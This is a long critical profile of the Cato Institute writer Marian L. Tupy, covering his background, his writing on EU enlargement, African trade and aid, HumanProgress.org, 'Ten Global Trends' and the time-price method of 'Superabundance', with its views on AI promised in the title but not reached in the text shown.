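# Marian L. Tupy: his career, his books and his views on artificial intelligence

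## From communist Czechoslovakia to the Cato Institute

Marian L. Tupy is a Czechoslovak-born policy researcher and writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He founded and edits HumanProgress.org, a website that collects data on long-run changes in living standards. He also co-wrote *Ten Global Trends Every Smart Person Should Know* (2020), a collection of charts, most of which show life getting better, and *Superabundance* (2022), which argues that population growth tends to make resources more plentiful. Before founding the website, he wrote mainly about trade, foreign aid and government in Europe and Africa, and much of his later outlook already appears in that work.

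### Four countries

Most public information about Tupy's early life comes from interviews he gave decades later. The Atlas Society (2023), which promotes the ideas of the novelist Ayn Rand, posted a transcript of one. Its chief executive, Jennifer Grossman, introduced him as a native of communist Czechoslovakia who moved with his parents to South Africa, completed his studies in Britain and then went to the United States. Tupy described the same moves in *Don't worry, things are getting better* (2022), an interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub, and added that his family first visited the West after the Berlin Wall fell.

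Neither interview dates the move to South Africa. The closest clue is Tupy's testimony, which the Cato Institute published as *Zimbabwe*, that he first visited Zimbabwe in 1993. That would fit a family already living in neighboring South Africa, but it doesn't prove they were.

His birthplace is also uncertain. Grossman named only Czechoslovakia, which split into the Czech Republic and Slovakia at the start of 1993. His official biography, the Cato Institute's *Marian L. Tupy*, lists no birthplace. He presented a paper, *European Union after the Enlargement* (2005), in Bratislava, and later spoke on corruption at a conference there that the Cato Institute organized with a Slovak business magazine. These events hint at a Slovak connection, but a specialist in Central European economies would have reason to take part in both wherever he was born.

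Tupy's official biography lists a BA in international relations and classics from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and a PhD in international relations from the University of St Andrews in Scotland, but gives no year for either degree.

### His account of how his views formed

Tupy told Grossman that he had been an anti-socialist since about the age of ten, when he became old enough to notice his surroundings, and that his deeply anti-communist grandparents had tutored him in these views. He remembered bad food, bad clothes, dirty streets and a general grayness. By the late 1980s, he said, the society was still oppressive, but nobody was getting shot for mildly dissenting views.

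He said this left him opposed to something but not in favor of anything. He found something to support in *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's 1957 novel in which inventors and industrialists withdraw from a society that lives off their work. He said the book made him pro-capitalist, and that it mattered to him that it made a moral case for capitalism as well as an economic one.

Tupy gave these recollections more than thirty years later, and the setting, an organization devoted to Rand, may have led him to give her a larger role. When The Hub's interviewer asked where his optimism came from, he talked about moving between countries and reading history, and did not mention her. The two accounts are compatible, but it is hard to tell from them how much the novel influenced him.

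In both interviews, Tupy says that living in four places left him asking why some countries are so much richer than others. He told Grossman that what needs explaining is how a few Western countries got out of poverty in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, not poverty itself, since everybody was once poor.

His answer, in The Bill Walton Show's *Marian Tupy Transcript* (2023), was political. He credited the spread of liberty in the eighteenth century, particularly the idea that the law should treat everyone alike. People had always owned things, he argued, but rulers could take them, and an inventor usually needed a king's or a duke's permission to put an invention to use. Once those powers shrank, ordinary people could try out their ideas. He contrasted South Korea, whose government answers to its citizens, with North Korea, which extracts labor from its people. He conceded that unfree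 countries can still grow richer by adopting what free countries invent, which helps his theory account for fast growth under authoritarian governments. Economic historians have rival explanations for the same break, including cheap coal, high British wages and colonial trade, and comparing the two Koreas can't show which is right.

### Cato, and when he got there

The Cato Institute publishes policy papers, places articles in newspapers and sends its staff to testify before Congress, generally in favor of lower taxes, freer trade and less regulation. Its *Guide to Policy Experts* describes its energy program as an effort to leave matters such as energy consumption and environmental standards to the market instead of government planners. When Tupy interviewed the economist Tyler Cowen for *Progress, Classical Liberalism, and the New Right*, Cowen defined a classical liberal as someone who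 believes in capitalism, limited government, free trade, sound money, peace, free speech and toleration. A libertarian, he said, is a more radical version who wants to minimize government as far as possible. Cowen had always regarded Cato as classically liberal, though it is more often called libertarian.

Tupy probably joined Cato in 2003 or a little earlier. His official biography gives no start date. Bill Walton, introducing him on The Bill Walton Show, said he had been at Cato "over two decades". The show's *Marian L. Tupy* page dates that episode to November 17, 2023, so Walton's remark, taken literally, means Tupy arrived before the end of 2003. His earliest dated piece on Cato's site is a commentary of February 26, 2003, *The European Rift Goes Beyond Politics*. Its byline now carries his present title, so it doesn't prove he was on the staff when he wrote it.

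His posts at Cato are easier to trace. In December 2005 he was assistant director of its Project on Global Economic Liberty. By December 2010 he was a policy analyst at its Center for Global Liberty and Prosperity, where he has stayed. In an undated biography, *Marian L. Tupy*, the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) calls him a senior policy analyst and already mentions the website. The Hub introduced him as a senior fellow in October 2022, and he still holds that post. None of these sources gives the dates of his promotions.

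### Europe: the market without the rulebook

Tupy published the February 2003 commentary while eight formerly communist countries were preparing to join the European Union. Several of their governments had just backed American policy on Iraq, which annoyed France. Tupy argued that the economic split went deeper than the diplomatic one. France and Germany were struggling to preserve their public pensions, while Poland and Hungary had partly privatized theirs. Estonia had a flat income tax, and Slovakia was planning a 20 percent flat tax, private pension funds and school vouchers. He expected Britain to lead a reforming bloc with the new members and hold the Franco-German alliance in check. That forecast has not held up, since Britain left the Union in 2020.

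Tupy made the fuller case that September in *EU Enlargement* (2003). The paper argues that growth comes from access to markets combined with liberalization at home, and that EU membership is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A free-trade agreement would have given the eight countries access to Western customers without binding them to Western rules on labor, agriculture and the environment. The Cato Institute's summary of the paper puts the cost of the environmental rules alone at up to 120 billion euros. Labor rules designed for more productive economies would make many Eastern workers less competitive, and farm subsidies would favor the existing members. Tupy accepted that the single market would make up for part of the loss. He wanted the new members, once inside, to defend their national vetoes, resist common taxes and push for reform or abolition of the farm subsidies.

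Growth in the region after 2004 can't settle whether Tupy was right, because he predicted that it would be lower than free-trade agreements would have produced, and none of the eight countries tried that alternative. He returned to the subject in an undated article for the *Wall Street Journal Europe*, where he put the implicit costs of protectionism and regulation at no less than €2,552 per person in each of the countries he discussed. He acknowledged that this was not a scientific cost-benefit analysis, and he did not call for any country to leave the EU.

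### Africa: tariffs and aid

Tupy's work on sub-Saharan Africa shows the same preference for domestic reform. In 2005, during the World Trade Organization's Doha round of negotiations, campaigners were blaming rich countries' tariffs and farm subsidies for African poverty. In *Trade Liberalization and Poverty Reduction in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Tupy agreed that those policies did harm. He put rich countries' farm support at about $280 billion in 2004 and called their free-trade rhetoric hypocritical. But he thought the main causes of African poverty were internal: political instability, weak property rights and the region's own trade barriers.

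According to the paper, rich countries and sub-Saharan Africa had nearly the same average applied tariffs in 1983, at 23.7 and 22.1 percent. Twenty years later, rich countries' tariffs had fallen to 3.9 percent, while sub-Saharan Africa's were still 17.7 percent. South Asia's had fallen from 60.1 to 18.2 percent. Tupy reported that liberalization within Africa could raise trade among African countries by 54 percent and would provide over a third of the region's potential gains from freer trade worldwide. African governments could secure those gains without waiting for the European Union or the United States to act.

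Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cited World Bank estimates in which developing countries gained $113 billion a year from their own partial liberalization and $45 billion from partial liberalization by rich countries. Those totals cover all developing countries, and Tupy himself expected countries such as India and Brazil to gain more from freer trade than Africa would. He also showed that the fifth of countries with the freest trade had an average income of $23,938 per person in 2002, compared with $1,883 in the most restricted fifth. Rich countries may find it easier to open their markets, so the gap doesn't show how much of the wealth came from trade.

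He held this position for years. In *The World Bank Backs African Trade Liberalization*, Tupy (2012) repeated a comparison from the 2005 paper. In 1997, African countries charged average tariffs of 34 percent on farm goods from other African countries, while industrial countries charged 24 percent on African farm goods. Tupy and his Cato colleague Dalibor Rohac (2015) again criticized Western tariffs and subsidies and again concluded that the West could not solve the root cause of African poverty.

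His biographies also credit him with work on the Council on Foreign Relations' Commission on Angola, without specifying his role. The Council, an American foreign-policy organization, set up the commission to study an oil-rich country that had recently emerged from a 27-year civil war. *Elite Group Urges Embracing Angola* (Lobe, 2007) reported that the 23-member group wanted closer American ties with Angola, including military ones, together with pressure for fair elections and action against corruption. The commission's report, *Toward an Angola Strategy* (Wisner, Mai and Nash), also favored "sustained assistance." That seems inconsistent with Tupy's own view of aid, and the commission's recommendations cannot be assumed to be his.

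### The Zimbabwe hearing

He set out that view before a House subcommittee on December 2, 2010. President Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, was then sharing power in Zimbabwe with the opposition Movement for Democratic Change. The subcommittee's chairman, Donald Payne, had introduced a bill to cancel Zimbabwe's debt and expand assistance.

In his written statement, Tupy called the collapse man-made and traced it to Mugabe's defeat in a referendum. Fearing that he would lose the next election, Mugabe seized the land of the commercial farmers who financed the opposition. Export earnings collapsed. Land titles became worthless as collateral, so the banking system broke down. The central bank responded by printing money, which led to one of the worst hyperinflations in history.

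He asked Congress to keep sanctions on the people responsible, work for a ban on Zimbabwe's blood diamonds and expand Voice of America's radio broadcasts, which ran for only an hour. In support of the broadcasts, he drew on his childhood and said he could personally attest to what truthful information does to a tyranny. He opposed aid to the government, even if the opposition came to power. He argued that aid discourages reform and that Zimbabwe had legalized foreign currency because it had no aid to fall back on. His main figures were for Africa and Asia between 1975 and 2005. Africa received $24.60 of aid per person each year and its income per person shrank slightly, while China received $1.50 and grew at 7.9 percent a year.

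That comparison doesn't prove the conclusion by itself. Donors send money to places that are doing badly, so heavy aid and slow growth would go together even if aid did no harm. The transcript in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Zimbabwe* (2010) shows that Payne pressed Tupy on whether he also opposed the money going to Iraq and Afghanistan. Tupy said he did, and that his position was consistent. Payne also raised the Marshall Plan, which had paid for Europe's recovery after the Second World War. Tupy promised four differences. He said the plan cost less than Africa had received over forty years, it ended after four years, and it rebuilt economies that were already developed. "We know how to reconstruct," he said. "We don't know how to develop." The chairman's time ran out before Tupy gave the fourth difference.

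Tupy's written statement cited reports of Chinese prisoners working in Zimbabwean mines. When a congressman asked about the reports, Tupy said they were anecdotal and came from Zimbabweans he had contacted in recent months.

He pointed to Hong Kong, Singapore, Chile, South Korea and Taiwan as examples to follow, and concluded that only a free economy can produce prosperity. South Korea and Taiwan are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because their governments directed credit and protected chosen industries during the years of fastest growth.

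### Malthusianism

Zimbabwe was destitute despite having platinum, gold and diamonds. Tupy attributes this to a lack of secure property and honest government, and his later books extend that reasoning from single countries to the whole planet. They argue against Malthusianism, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, which holds that a growing population will outrun its resources, eventually leaving less for each person.

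Tupy thinks the idea survives because it is intuitive. He told The Hub that if friends are sharing one pizza, every new guest makes the slices smaller. He objects that the guests can bring pizzas too.

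## HumanProgress.org and "Ten Global Trends"

Tupy built HumanProgress.org, which went online on October 30, 2013. According to the Cato Institute's *The Inauguration of HumanProgress.org*, the site would let users compare indicators from many sources, calculate differences between countries and turn the results into charts. Robert Zoellick, a former president of the World Bank, gave the keynote address at the launch.

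When The Hub asked Tupy how the idea came about, he said that people had long collected statistics, but the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and others only began offering large data sets for free around 2010 to 2012, just as graphics became good enough to display them. His rule was to use data from such third parties or from credible individual academics, with an exception for his own work on *Superabundance*.

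The rule addresses the suspicion that a libertarian think tank is making up its numbers, but it doesn't determine which numbers the site shows readers, and the third parties sometimes have ties to Cato. Hudgins (2013), in *Cato's HumanProgress.org Quantifies Good News*, counted eighteen categories of data at the launch and mentioned that the site included the Economic Freedom of the World reports, which Cato publishes in the United States.

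Tupy introduced the site in a 2013 essay for Reason, *Human Progress*, where he wrote that he considered freedom and openness important causes of progress but would "let the evidence speak for itself." The John Templeton Foundation, one of the site's two main funders, gives a more pointed purpose on its grant page, which is to demonstrate with data that economic and political freedoms are crucial to progress. Funding for a set conclusion is a reason to check what the charts leave out, though it doesn't make them wrong. The site's *Who We Are* page names an advisory board that includes the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economists Angus Deaton and Joel Mokyr.

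### The newsletter and the index

The site's newsletter, Doomslayer, started around 2024 and carries essays, a podcast and weekly roundups of good news. *Progress Roundup* (Cochran, 2026) reported that American wood storks had recovered from about 5,000 nesting pairs to more than 10,000, that the water volume in Kazakhstan's part of the Aral Sea had nearly doubled in twenty years, and that only nine countries still practiced large-scale forced labor in 2024. Because such roundups omit bad news by design, they can correct for gloomy newspaper coverage but don't show how the good and the bad balance out.

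The essays cover topics from olive oil prices to robot housekeepers, and a few deal with AI. Tupy writes some of them. *A Vindication of Bjorn Lomborg* defends the Danish writer of *The Skeptical Environmentalist*. A Danish committee had accused Lomborg of scientific dishonesty, but the country's science ministry later threw out the ruling. Tupy argued that Lomborg deserves trust because thousands of critics wanted him to fail, which gave him a strong incentive to avoid mistakes. That incentive is a reason to expect Lomborg to be careful, but it can't replace checking his figures.

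In January 2026 the site added the American Abundance Index. It builds on the central measure of *Superabundance*, the time price, which is the working time needed to buy something. Human Progress' *American Abundance Index* explains that the calculation divides an index of average hourly earnings by the consumer price index to show how much of a standard basket of goods an hour of work buys. In Human Progress' *A New Way to Understand American Abundance*, Tupy and Pooley reported that this amount rose 13.84 percent between March 2006 and December 2025, or about 1.1 extra hours of purchasing power for every eight hours worked.

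That comes to roughly 0.7 percent a year. Economists call the same ratio the real hourly wage, so the index mainly presents a familiar statistic in a more intuitive unit. The "upskilling" versions need more caution because they assume that a worker gradually moves from entry-level food service pay toward the average wage. They would rise even if prices stayed the same and no job's pay increased.

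### The book

Tupy wrote *Ten Global Trends Every Smart Person Should Know* (Cato Institute, 2020) with Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, who had also spoken at the website's launch. Bailey had earlier written *Liberation Biology* (2005), which argued for the biotech revolution, and *The End of Doom* (2015), about the environment. Tupy told The Atlas Society that *Ten Global Trends* covers 78 trends, though the table of contents in a bookseller's listing stops at 76.

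Each trend gets two pages, with text on the left and a chart on the right, according to Lardas's (2020) favorable review, *The World is getting better*. The book opens with ten large trends, followed by shorter groups of trends on subjects such as health, violence, work and farming. Tupy said he and Bailey deliberately left out theory and presented only facts, with a little explanation of what each chart shows.

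This makes the book usable for readers who dislike Cato's politics. The short texts still contain some theory. The entry on poverty dates the start of the decline to political and economic liberalization, and the entry on famine partly credits democracy and a free press. The format leaves no room to explain when a trend might stop, and three of the ten have since faltered.

### Poverty

The second trend, which the website reproduces as *The End of Poverty*, combines two sets of figures. The economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson estimated that nearly 84 percent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, on less than about $1.90 a day. World Bank figures put the share at 42 percent in 1981 and 8.6 percent in 2018. According to the entry, less than 5 percent would be destitute in 2030 at that pace, and the United Nations' goal of ending extreme poverty by then "might even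 be attainable."

It now looks out of reach. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* puts the rate at 10 percent in 2026, only three percentage points below 2015, and projects about 9 percent for 2030. These figures aren't directly comparable with the book's because the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025, which added 125 million people to the count, according to bne IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily* (2025). But the new figures show the slowdown too.

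Max Roser explained the cause in Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025). In 1990 most of the world's poorest people lived in countries that then grew quickly, such as China and Indonesia. Today most of the poorest live in economies that have stagnated for a long time. Madagascar's output per person is about what it was in 1950, and its average income is below the poverty line, so even dividing income equally would leave everyone in extreme poverty. If current trends hold, Roser expects the number of extremely poor people to fall from 831 million in 2025 to 793 million in 2030 and then rise. He had published the same warning in May 2019, over a year before the book came out.

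Human Progress' *Global Extreme Poverty Rate Fell from 2022 to 2025* correctly reports that the rate fell from 10.5 to 9.9 percent. That is a decline of 0.2 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.9 in the book's figures for 1981 to 2018.

### Hunger

Human Progress' *The End of Famine*, the fifth trend, uses the food available per person as its main measure. The world average rose from 2,196 calories a day in 1961 to 2,962 in 2017. In sub-Saharan Africa, it rose from about 1,800 to 2,449, roughly what the Portuguese had in the early 1960s. In 1968, when the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the following decade, 34 of 152 countries had fewer than 2,000 calories per person. By 2017, only 2 of 173 did.

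The entry ends by observing that famines have all but disappeared outside war zones. Famine deaths have declined over the long run. Human Progress' *Famines Kill Far Fewer People Today Than They Did in the Past* reports more than a million from 2020 to 2023, whereas tolls above 10 million a decade were once common.

Progress against chronic hunger has been worse. An average food supply can rise while many people still can't afford enough to eat, so the United Nations also estimates how many are undernourished. Our World in Data's *Progress on reducing global hunger has stagnated* puts their share of the world's population at 7.6 percent in 2017. Hunger then increased sharply in 2020 and 2021. The World Food Programme's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* shows it falling again, from 8.6 percent in 2022 to 7.8 percent in 2025, or about 645 million people. The agencies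 revise their estimates, so small differences mean little, but the share in 2025 seems to be about the same as it was eight years earlier, when the book's data ended. Nearly half of the hungry, 309 million, live in Africa, according to Nutrition Insight's *Global hunger eases but healthy diet costs stall women's and children's nutrition*.

### Democracy

The eighth trend, the spread of democracy, has held up worst. Human Progress' *Democracy on the March* uses scores from the Center for Systemic Peace, which rates countries from −10, for a tyranny like North Korea, to 10, for a free society like Norway. The share of countries scoring at least 7 rose from 31 percent in 1989 to 49 percent in 2017, while the share at −7 or below fell from 39 to 11 percent.

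Our World in Data cites an edition of that data set that ends in 2018. For later years, the fullest source is the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which draws on thousands of country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and finds that 74 percent of people live in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005.

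India's 1.4 billion people account for about 17 of the 24 percentage points in that jump. Our World in Data explains that the classification it uses moved India from democracy to "electoral autocracy" in 2017, while other sources still consider it a democracy. Nord and colleagues estimate that the level of democracy is back to that of 1995 when every country counts equally, and to that of 1978 when countries are weighted by population.

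Richter (2026), in *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*, reports milder findings from the American organization Freedom House. It found that global freedom had declined for a twentieth straight year, but that the share of countries rated "Free" had been roughly stable since 2005. None of these measures shows democracy still spreading. The website acknowledges this in *Democracy's Recent Regress*, which calls the trends alarming and warns that progress in other areas could suffer.

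### Why people miss good news

In a 2016 survey quoted on the publisher's page for the Cato Institute's *Ten Global Trends Every Smart Person Should Know*, 65 percent of Americans thought the world was getting worse and 6 percent thought it was getting better. Tupy's explanation for this pessimism begins with evolution. He told The Hub that the world was so dangerous for most of history that optimists probably died out faster than people who saw threats everywhere.

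He also cited the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People worry more about terrorism than about car crashes, although crashes are the greater danger. Timing makes this worse because disasters tend to happen much faster than improvements, as when the World Trade Center, which took years to build, was destroyed in hours.

Tupy thinks the media and political parties exploit these habits. Bad news sells, and he cited laboratory experiments in which people who claimed to want good news looked first at the bad news on a split screen. In his view, whichever American party is out of power insists that everything is going wrong, because admitting progress would give its opponents credit. In 2013 he also blamed ideology, arguing that people who believe capitalism is immoral or destructive find it hard to accept that life has improved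 under it.

The evolutionary part is plausible but hard to test. It also can't explain why Americans were gloomier than the average for the 17 countries surveyed, since all of them share the same evolutionary past, though media and party politics might. The charge of ideology applies to both sides, because someone who credits free markets with progress has a motive to play down a trend that has stalled. Above all, only the data on a particular fear can show that it is mistaken, however well we can explain why people are pessimistic.

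### Disputes over the statistics

The data depend on what the book counts. For its ninth trend, "The Long Peace," it counts pairs of countries at war with each other each year, and the Human Progress version of the entry describes a general decline since 1945. That measure excludes civil wars, though Pinker, who also argues that violence has declined, pointed out in the World Economic Forum's *Are levels of global violence falling?* (2016) that civil wars had caused most recent battle deaths.

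The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected to the usual counts for another reason. According to a course handout by the Oxford philosopher Mogensen, Braumoeller wanted to know how often states that could fight each other actually did. Most pairs of countries, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have no realistic way of going to war, so the peace between them doesn't show whether humanity has become less warlike.

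Averages can also rise while some people lose ground. Tupy himself noted in 2013 that African life expectancy had improved greatly over the long run, but South Africa's fell from 62 years in 1990 to 52 in 2011 because of AIDS. He told The Atlas Society that whenever he used average American wages, critics objected that billionaires' incomes distorted them, so for *Superabundance* he switched to the wages of blue-collar and unskilled workers. That answers the objection about billionaires, but an average within each group still can't show what happened to a worker whose factory closed. The American Abundance Index went back to average earnings for its headline figure, although it includes a blue-collar version and carries a warning that averages may not match individual experience.

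The book's predictions are also open to question. Its poverty projection extended a past rate of decline without any analysis of whether the countries responsible could sustain it. Its entry on war repeated a 2017 forecast by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, that wars between states would probably continue to decline through 2040. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years after the book was published. One war doesn't refute a forecast about how often wars happen, but a decline in the number of wars is little reassurance if a single war can be enormous.

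### Conditional optimism

Tupy denies that he extends trends in this way. He told The Hub it was "absolutely vital" to understand that he was not arguing that everything would work out, and he mentioned Russia's nuclear threats and a possible conflict over Taiwan. He said he expected life to keep improving if politicians leave people alone, people don't kill each other and no asteroid hits the Earth. He did not claim to know whether innovation was speeding up or slowing down.

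He had taken this position from the start. In the 2013 essay he recalled that Western European income per person rose 127 percent between 1820 and 1914, an unusually peaceful period. After the First World War began, British life expectancy fell from 52 years to 40 in four years, so a forecast made in 1913 by extending the trend would have been badly wrong.

The conditions make his optimism easier to defend but harder to test, since he could blame almost any reversal on war or bad government. Everyone agrees that wars and asteroids are harmful, but the theory that progress depends on politicians leaving people alone is contested, and a book of charts designed to avoid theory can't establish it. Roser, for example, thinks that growth is what lifts poor countries out of poverty, but that social policy and direct support for poor households also make an important difference.

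## Measuring abundance in "Superabundance"

*Superabundance* grew out of a bet. Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland and a senior fellow at Cato, thought that people respond to a shortage by using less, finding new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling, and that prices end up lower than before. Paul Ehrlich expected a growing population to make raw materials scarcer and more expensive. In 1980, Simon bet Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of any raw materials Ehrlich chose would fall.

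Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket's real price was higher after ten years, and they would pay him if it was lower. The world's population grew by about a fifth over the decade, but the basket's real price fell by 36 percent. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

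The inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket of metals fell 36 percent, but Ehrlich owed more than $360 because the debt was calculated in 1990 dollars. According to Tupy and his co-author Gale Pooley in Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), the basket's money price barely moved, ending at $1,003.93, while prices in general rose 57.4 percent. If the metals had kept up with inflation, they would have cost about $1,574. The difference is about $570, close to what Ehrlich paid.

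Simon offered Ehrlich another bet with the stakes raised to $20,000, but Ehrlich declined, according to Tupy's article *Earth Day's Bad Bet Against Humanity* (2026), written after Ehrlich died that March.

### Time prices

Tupy had extended Simon's comparison to 2017, probably in the Cato Institute's *Julian Simon Was Right*, which uses World Bank commodity prices. He told The Atlas Society that Pooley then called him and asked what would happen if they compared the prices with wages instead of just adjusting for inflation. *Why More People Means More Wealth* says in its biography of Pooley that he taught business management at Brigham Young University–Hawaii and held qualifications in property appraisal. By Pooley's measure, the five metals had become 40 percent cheaper over the decade, compared with 36 percent when adjusted only for inflation.

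The two men call this measure the time price:

time price = money price ÷ hourly pay

Tupy's example is a chocolate bar that costs $1 when a worker earns $10 an hour. Its time price is six minutes of work. If the bar later costs $2 and the worker earns $30 an hour, its time price is four minutes. The money price has doubled, but an hour of work now buys 15 bars instead of 10, so bars are 50 percent more abundant for that worker.

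The percentage gain in abundance is always larger than the percentage fall in the time price. If the time price falls by a third, abundance rises by 50 percent, and if it falls by three quarters, abundance rises by 300 percent.

The economist Jeremy Horpedahl, in Economist Writing Every Day's *“Superabundance” Review* (2022), thinks time prices are better than inflation-adjusted prices for following a single good, because an inflation adjustment only shows whether the good's price rose faster than other prices, not whether people can more easily afford it. He also points out that others used the method before the book. Simon used it in places, William Nordhaus used it for the history of lighting, and Michael Cox and Richard Alm had used it since the 1990s. Tupy and Pooley covered more goods and added a second calculation involving population.

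### What counts as superabundance

Suppose the population grew by 20 percent while the chocolate bar's time price fell from six minutes to four. Abundance per person would be 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5 times what it was, and abundance for the whole population would be 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8 times what it was. Tupy and Pooley compare the first figure to the size of a slice of pizza and the second to the size of the whole pizza.

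Tupy and Pooley define superabundance as abundance growing faster than population, but they haven't always used the same measure of abundance. Tupy told The Atlas Society that if population grows by 2 percent and abundance by 1 percent, they "just call that increasing abundance." He must have meant abundance per person, because if total abundance grew more slowly than the population, abundance per person would fall. Pooley and Tupy (2018), the paper that introduced the Simon Abundance Index, also compares population growth with time prices alone. The book's introduction gives the definition without specifying whether abundance is measured per person or for the whole population, while their summary of the book presents superabundance as a result of the whole-population analysis. Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026) explicitly uses the whole-population figure.

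That makes the test much easier to pass. The whole-population figure already includes population growth, so it rises faster than population whenever time prices fall at all. In his 2026 article, Tupy calculates that bread in England became 36.2 percent more abundant per person between 1700 and 1798, while the population grew by 62.3 percent. Bread therefore fails the per-person test for superabundance. But multiplying the two growth factors shows that the abundance of bread for the whole population rose by about 121 percent, which passes the whole-population test easily.

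### The data

The book applies the method to hundreds of goods. The table combines results from Tupy and Pooley's essays, Horpedahl's review, the economist Robert Whaples's review for the Independent Institute, and Coy's (2023) *New York Times* column, *An Economic Case Against Environmental Doomsayers*.

| Goods | Years | Measure of pay | Fall in time price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 commodities | 1980–2018 | World average hourly income | 71.6% | *Superabundance* |
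| 37 commodities | 1960–2018 | World GDP per hour worked | 83% | Horpedahl, Whaples |
| The wager's five metals | 1900–2018 | US blue-collar pay | 89.2% | Cato Unbound |
| The wager's five metals | 1900–2018 | US unskilled wages | 82.6% | Cato Unbound |
| Food in the US | 1919–2019 | US blue-collar pay | About 91% | Coy |
| 35 household goods, Sears against Walmart | 1979–2019 | US hourly pay | 70–75% by category | Whaples |

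The working time needed to buy each of the 50 commodities in the first row fell, by between 22 percent (zinc) and 87 percent (uranium). The book also follows 40 commodities from 1900, and some of those from 1850. The few exceptions include gold and crude oil, which became slightly less affordable for American workers between 1960 and 2018, and a gold necklace, which took about 3 percent more working time to buy at Walmart in 2019 than at Sears in 1979.

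Despite Tupy's switch to blue-collar and unskilled wages, the headline global result divides prices by GDP per hour worked, which includes profits and rents as well as wages. Anand Shankar, a doctoral student answering a reader's question in Iowa State University's *Is the Simon abundance index any good?*, objected that this ignores how income is distributed and makes time prices look too low. The index tracks changes, so the level matters less than he suggests, but the index would overstate the gain if typical pay grew more slowly than GDP per hour. Horpedahl says that median, average and unskilled wages in the United States all show the same trend since 1973.

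Most of these results also pass the per-person test. The 50 commodities became about 250 percent more abundant per person while population grew by 71 percent. *Luck or Insight* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports the narrowest margin. For unskilled American workers, the five metals became 386 percent more abundant between 1900 and 2019, while the world's population grew by 375 percent.

### The Simon Abundance Index

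Tupy and Pooley update the figures for the 50 commodities every year and publish them on Earth Day. The Simon Abundance Index multiplies abundance per person by population, with 1980 set at 100. By 2025, time prices had fallen by an average of 70.9 percent, so an hour of work bought 3.44 times as much. Population was 1.85 times its 1980 level. The index was therefore 3.44 × 1.85 × 100, or 636.4.

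The report's conclusion mistakenly describes the planet as more than six times better supplied "per capita." The figure per person is 3.44.

The book put the fall in time prices at 71.6 percent by 2018, slightly more than the 70.9 percent by 2025 in the latest report. Unless data revisions explain the difference, an hour of work bought no more of these commodities in 2025 than in 2018, and population growth accounts for the index's rise over that period. The index is about 9 percent below its 2020 peak of 700.8. Tupy and Pooley attribute the setback to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and stress that Simon never expected prices to fall every year.

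### Was Simon lucky?

In *Luck or Skill?* (2009), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski replayed the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2 percent of the time. The 1980s were among his 15 worst decades. He would also have won 59 percent of 25-year bets. According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022), Emmett and Grabowski got a similar but closer result for 1903 to 2015.

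Pooley and Tupy replied in *Luck or Insight* by recalculating the bets with time prices. Simon then wins 54.2 percent of them, not much better than chance. They also noted that the original contract was void if the United States was at war when it ended. Leaving out bets that ended during the world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror raises his share of wins to 69.9 percent. The clause is a poor reason to drop a third of the evidence when the question is whether resources become scarcer.

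Their 2021 essay also extends the original bet to 2018 to answer the claim that its outcome was luck. Using average prices for each year, they calculate that an hour of work bought 2.21 times as much of the metals in 1990 as in 1980. In 2018 it bought 2.34 times as much as in 1980, so nearly all of the gain came in the decade of the original bet.

The longer record is more favorable to Simon. In *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025), Hannah Ritchie found that each man would have won about half the time if they had bet on each metal separately. But she thinks ten years was too short to test either man's view, since wars and business cycles can obscure any trend. Real prices of the five metals are close to their 1900 levels, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. This is difficult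 to reconcile with Ehrlich's expectation that rising demand would exhaust supplies and push up prices.

### Cheaper resources or higher wages?

Flat real prices create a different problem for Tupy and Pooley. If metals cost about the same after inflation as they did in 1900, higher wages must account for almost all of the more than 80 percent fall in their time prices. Commodities in general show a similar pattern. In *From boom to bust*, a data set on 42 commodities, Jacks estimates that real prices rose 41 percent between 1900 and 2023, and 16 percent between 1975 and 2023. The starting year also affects the results. Oil prices were near a peak in 1980 because of the Iranian revolution, which helps explain why oil became much more affordable when measured from 1980 but slightly less affordable when measured from 1960.

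Tupy replies that higher wages belong in the measure. A farmer with a combine harvester produces cheaper grain and also earns more than his ancestors did with a scythe, and a time price captures both gains. Time prices work well as a measure of living standards but are less convincing as a measure of resources, because wages also rise when people get better at work unrelated to farming or mining. If workers doubled their pay by writing better software, the time price of copper would halve even if copper were no easier to mine.

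The data support the claim that people can afford far more raw materials than they used to. They are weaker evidence that the materials themselves have become easier to obtain, although production could hardly have grown so much at stable prices without large improvements in mining.

### What time prices leave out

Horpedahl thinks the book settles whether we are running out of resources, but he wanted it to say much more about everything else people buy. Services make up about two thirds of American consumer spending. The book has about a page on housing, and its health care figures cover only cosmetic procedures. Tupy and Pooley argue that other medical bills would also be lower if hospitals faced similar competition. Horpedahl replies that we can't know this, and that demand for heart surgery probably behaves very differently from demand for cosmetic procedures.

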